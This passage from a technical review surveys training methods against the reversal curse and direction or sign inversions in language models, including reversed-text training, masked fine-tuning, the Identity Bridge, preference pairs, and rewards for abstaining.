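Training can reduce some inversions, but mostly through different methods from those that reduce fabrication. Several methods let a model recall a fact in an order it never saw in training, but they mainly supply missing answers rather than correct backwards ones. Training on balanced signs or on pairs of opposite statements helps with material similar to the training examples but transfers poorly to other material. Rewards for admitting uncertainty can turn a guess about direction into "I don't know", but they help less when a model is confident in the wrong direction. Nearly all the experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

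### Adding reversed text

Training on "A is B" does not train a model to predict A from B, so the simplest remedy is to add text in which B comes first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The backward copies act like text in a second language that states the same facts.

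Reversing the order of all the words breaks up names, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". One version keeps names intact, and another cuts the text into random pieces and reverses only the order of the pieces. In a test with artificial five-word names, ordinary training scored 0%, word-by-word reversal 2% and reversal with intact names 100%. Random pieces of up to two words scored 23%, and pieces of up to five words scored 100%. The pieces apparently have to be as long as what the model must recall.

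Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on text about invented celebrities that put the name before the description, could not name anyone from a description. Adding text reversed in random pieces to the training data raised its score on this task to 99%. When the training text put the description first, the same addition raised its score for producing the description when given the name from 4% to 70%.

A model trained on reversed copies of invented biographies could give the right name 99% of the time from all six details about a person, but still almost never from the birth date alone. The name comes after all the other details in the reversed copies, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. A model trained on reversed text about a drug could likewise learn to name the drug only from a full description, and not from the one enzyme a user asks about.

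Gains were also small when Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch. Given a parent's name, the model named the celebrity child at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. Its average on standard benchmarks was slightly lower, 47.6% against 49.4%.

Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained models only from right to left and report that this resolves the reversal curse. Their example is a model that fills the blank before "is the author of Harry Potter" with J.K. Rowling. But any sentence that begins with her name trains a right-to-left model to predict the name from the words after it. The model should instead have trouble going from the start of a sentence to its end. The 7-billion-parameter version also did worse on trivia questions, answering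 39% correctly compared with 57% for a matching left-to-right model.

### Hiding words and asking for them back

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, give the model the missing practice without reversing any text. They prompt an ordinary model with a passage in which random words are hidden, and train it to write out the full passage. When the hidden words are "Daphne Barrington", the model has to produce her name from her description.

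The table gives scores on questions that reverse the order of the training text. The last column comes from 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, which are very unlikely to be in the models' pretraining data. LLaDA 8B is a diffusion model, and the other rows are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Invented people, name first | Invented people, description first | Invented biographies | Recent events |
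|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Reversed text, names intact | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Hidden words | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

These scores are the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. They also differ from the earlier results for reversed text. Golovneva and colleagues got 89.7% with intact names where Pan and colleagues got 12.5%. Differences in models, scoring and the number of paraphrases could all have contributed.

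Paraphrases of a fact help more with reverse questions when they change the order of the information. Thirty paraphrases with the name first raised Llama's forward score to 91%, but its reverse score only to 0.4%. On the Wikipedia articles, paraphrases that kept the original order raised the reverse score from 28% to 40%, and paraphrases that rearranged the information raised it to 63%.

Diffusion models get this practice in their normal training. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned five models on facts in one order and tested them on the same facts in reverse. On one dataset, the diffusion models LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B answered 81.5% and 35.0% of the reversed questions. The three autoregressive models, including the newer Qwen 3.5 4B, each answered at most 2.8%. Dream started out as an autoregressive model, which may explain why it scored lower than LLaDA.

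How a model represents position also affects reverse accuracy. In a one-layer diffusion model, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when information about a word's position was mixed into its content. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the method most current models use, which adjusts only how strongly positions attend to each other. It was 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a bonus or penalty for distance to the attention score.

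A model can fail to invert a relation even when the names appear in the same order as in training. In *DiffER*, LLaDA learned sentences such as "A's parent is B" and then correctly answered 92% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" It correctly answered 47% of questions like "Who is B's child?", but only 24% of those like "Whose child is A?", where A still comes first. *DiffER* proposes training that hides whole names at once, adds 200 facts in both orders and teaches the model to complete "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's" with "child". This raised the scores on both child questions by only 3 to 4 points.

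That completion exercise is the closest of these remedies to training against inversions, because the model has to produce the relation rather than a name. But the scores count correct names, so they don't show whether the model got better at choosing relations.

### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add training statements that are true by definition. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the training data contains six statements that the name of Alice's husband is Bob. The added statements, which appear once each, are that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. The model is then tested on whether it can name Bob's wife.

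With only the forward fact, Llama-3.2-1B answered none of these questions. With the extra statements, it answered nearly 50%, and the result was similar for parents and children. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows how statements without new information can help. Each entry in this table represents the strength of a link the model could learn.

| From | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
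| Alice | 1 (identity) | 1 (husband) |
| Bob | ? | 1 (identity) |

Many sets of weights would fit the training data. In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours the set with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower for matrices with a simple pattern. With the two identity entries, the norm is 2.24 if the link from Bob to Alice is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the model learns the link. Without them, the norm is 1 if the link is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the model does not learn it.

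The completed table links Bob to both names, so the model has to use the word "wife" to choose between them. Llama often failed to do this. Early in training, it almost always answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. This error faded within about 200 steps but then slowly returned. The proof assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite representations, which is only approximately true in a real model.

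The method also depends on short names and on wording. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long, which fits Wang and Sun's explanation that models fail to bind the pieces of a name. When the researchers replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts.

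### Does the model learn one fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. They compared models that fill in hidden words, like BERT, with ordinary models trained by Pan and colleagues' method. The training data included many facts in both orders, but each test fact only as "A is B". The table shows how often the models then produced A when given B.

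| Test | BERT-style model | Ordinary model with hidden words | When A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training also scored close to 0%. When the researchers trained the ordinary model with hidden words, hiding A some of the time was almost enough. The BERT-style model succeeded reliably only when they sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B.

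Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude from the models' hidden states that both kinds of model store the two directions of a fact as separate entries but arrange them differently. A linear probe confused a fact's reverse with unrelated facts in the ordinary model, and mainly with other facts about the same A in the BERT-style model.

If they are right, a model needs backward practice on each fact. Hiding A in existing text is enough, so developers don't have to find reversed sentences. The Identity Bridge is a partial exception, because Alice appears as an answer in its training data but never as the answer to a question about Bob.

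Separate entries would also complicate corrections. A developer who trains a model to say that a drug inhibits an enzyme may leave its answer to "Which drug activates this enzyme?" unchanged. That is an inference from experiments on recall, and nobody seems to have tested it on relations with a sign.

### Could two-way training cause over-reversal?

A method that makes reversal easier could also make false reversals more likely. In Jeon and colleagues' one-layer model, training the model to predict a hidden "smoking" in the true sentence "Smoking causes lung cancer" strengthens an association from "lung cancer" to "smoking" that ignores both word order and the relation. The same association would support "smoking" as the missing word in "Lung cancer causes __", which would be a direction error.

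Larger models have other components that could prevent this. Jeon and colleagues don't establish when reusing an association becomes harmful, and they warn that an encoding such as ALiBi, which worked best for reversing facts, may do worse on tasks that depend on order. Tests of the remedies mostly use relations with a valid inverse, such as parent and child, so a model could pass them by reversing every relation.

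Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, trained models in both directions to find phrases that refer to the same thing. That relation is symmetric, so both directions are valid, but the researchers still had to add a third exercise in which the model lists phrases that refer to nothing earlier in the text. Two-way training on technical relations would need similar exercises in which the right answer is that the reverse does not hold.

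### Learning the size of an effect but not its sign

The remedies so far concern which name a model recalls. It is harder to learn from text whether one thing raises or lowers another, because a correlation in the data can have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Patients who receive a strong drug may die more often than others, even if the drug saves lives, because doctors give it to the sickest. Assigning the drug at random would reveal the true sign.

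Models might therefore learn signs better from experimental data. *Evidence-Type Competition*, a study from July 2026, tests this with a 26-million-parameter model trained from scratch on artificial worlds. Each prompt gave four records of a world's variables and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. In the test worlds, a hidden common cause made Y tend to be low when X was high, although raising X raised Y.

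The share of experimental data in training rose in six steps from 0 to 100%, while the prompts contained only observations. The size of the model's predicted effect grew from 0.17 to 0.38, but its sign stayed negative, as in the observations. Accuracy on the sign in individual worlds varied between 20% and 50% with no upward trend.

The records in the prompt mattered much more. The next table compares three models trained only on experimental questions but with different kinds of records in their prompts.

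| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Almost no effect | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Experiments only | 41 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Even a perfect reader would get the sign wrong in about 9% of worlds because of random variation in the records, so the four errors in the last row may be noise. Without retraining, the second model gave the right sign in seven of nine worlds when the observations were removed from its prompts. It had learned to use experiments, but the observations overrode them. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still gave the wrong sign in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed prompts, compared with 3 of 50 with experiments alone.

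The 41 correct signs are weaker evidence than they seem. Raising X raised Y in every training world and every one of these test worlds, so a model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50 out of 50. Tests on worlds from the CLadder benchmark revealed a bias toward predicting increases. When the true effect was a decrease, the experiments-only model predicted the wrong sign in 24 of 27 worlds.

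Retraining with a random sign for each world fixed part of the problem. On familiar worlds, the experiments-only model's predicted effects rose from 18% to 74% of their true size, which required reading the sign. The model trained on mixed prompts learned almost nothing. On the CLadder worlds, the experiments-only model's bias toward an increase fell only from 0.23 to 0.21. Balanced signs in the training data therefore seem necessary but not sufficient, at least in models this small.

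### Training on pairs that differ only in direction

Minimal pairs address inversions more directly. "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle" contain the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by vocabulary alone. The improvement tends to be narrow, however. Training on such examples helped ESIM and the InFi-Checkers with similar test cases, but much less with other word-order changes or with real mistakes.

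To reduce inversions, developers could use preference training, which makes one text more probable relative to another. Suppose the better text is "Insulin lowers blood glucose" and the worse one is "Insulin raises blood glucose". The word "Insulin" contributes equally to both and cancels out, so the training signal starts at the verb. Ordinary training on the correct sentence rewards the model for predicting every word in it, including "Insulin".

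If the better text always contains the same verb, such as "lowers", the model can learn to prefer that verb everywhere. Adding a second pair, in which "Glucagon raises blood glucose" is the better text, would prevent that. Roles need to be balanced in the same way, since Li and Webb's small models failed on reversed roles when each word had filled only one role in training. No published study seems to have tested this kind of preference training on long technical explanations.

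Changing the architecture may also help models handle relations that the prompt states. The model in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* compresses each finished sentence into a single vector, which it can use when writing later sentences. It learned faster than GPT-2 to reverse a stated father-son relation. It is a small model trained on at most 50 million tokens, so the result may not hold at the size of current systems.

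### Rewarding the right sign

Calculations don't need labelled pairs, because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Rewarding only the final sign could reinforce faulty working, because two sign errors can cancel.

Suppose a result is the product of ten factors, and a model gets the sign of each factor wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The final sign is right in 55% of attempts, but all ten signs are right in only 35%. If training rewarded only the final sign, more than a third of the rewarded attempts would contain at least two sign errors. Rewarding the full value of a determinant is safer, because wrong signs on terms of different sizes usually change the total. For derivations, a program would also have to check the intermediate steps.

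The evidence that such rewards reduce sign errors is indirect. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and o1 got every determinant right in *LinAlg-Bench*, but it differs from the weaker models in many other ways. Pan and colleagues hid parts of worked mathematics solutions and trained models to restore them. This raised accuracy on two datasets more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the models made fewer sign errors.

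Yin and colleagues use their right-to-left model to choose among an ordinary model's answers, scoring each answer by how well the question can be predicted from it. Combining this score with the ordinary one improved results by up to 6.6% and 15% on two sets of competition problems. The researchers prove that the method penalises invented reasoning if the reasoning makes the question harder to reconstruct. An inversion may not make the question harder to reconstruct. For example, "What does insulin do to blood glucose?" can be predicted about as well from "Insulin raises blood glucose" as from the correct answer.

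### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training against fabrication often targets what a model does when it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

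p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for three kinds of answer.

| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess at a birthday | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| Random guess between "raises" and "lowers" | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Answer that is 95% likely to be right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

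A penalty of more than 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer makes guessing a birthday score worse on average than abstaining, but guessing a direction still scores better until the penalty reaches a full point. A mild penalty could therefore stop a model from inventing dates without changing how it guesses directions. The same method can reduce both kinds of error, but only if developers set the penalty high enough for two-way questions. A reward that checked only whether names and citations exist would give full marks to an answer containing an inversion.

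The last row of the table also applies when a model has 95% confidence in a direction that is backwards. At that confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 points, so the model answers and loses 3. If the question is in the training set, the loss makes that answer less likely next time. For questions outside the training set, the model has to identify which of its high-confidence answers are unreliable.

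Hidden states could help identify which answers to withhold, since Tan and colleagues' probe detected some of the errors that a model repeated every time. Stated confidence would be a worse guide. In Kumar and colleagues' tests of causal direction, wrong answers came with more confidence than right ones. Where that happens, a model that withheld its less confident answers would tend to lose correct ones first.

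Even without training, giving models the option not to commit to an answer removed most of the persistent confident errors that Kim and colleagues studied, which suggests that many of those beliefs were less firm than they seemed. The same option hardly reduced the contradictions in Arcuschin and colleagues' paired questions.

A model that has firmly learned the wrong direction needs the right fact, in its training data or in the prompt. If developers correct it by training, they should test the correction in both orders, for example with "What does insulin do to blood glucose?" and "Which hormone lowers blood glucose?"
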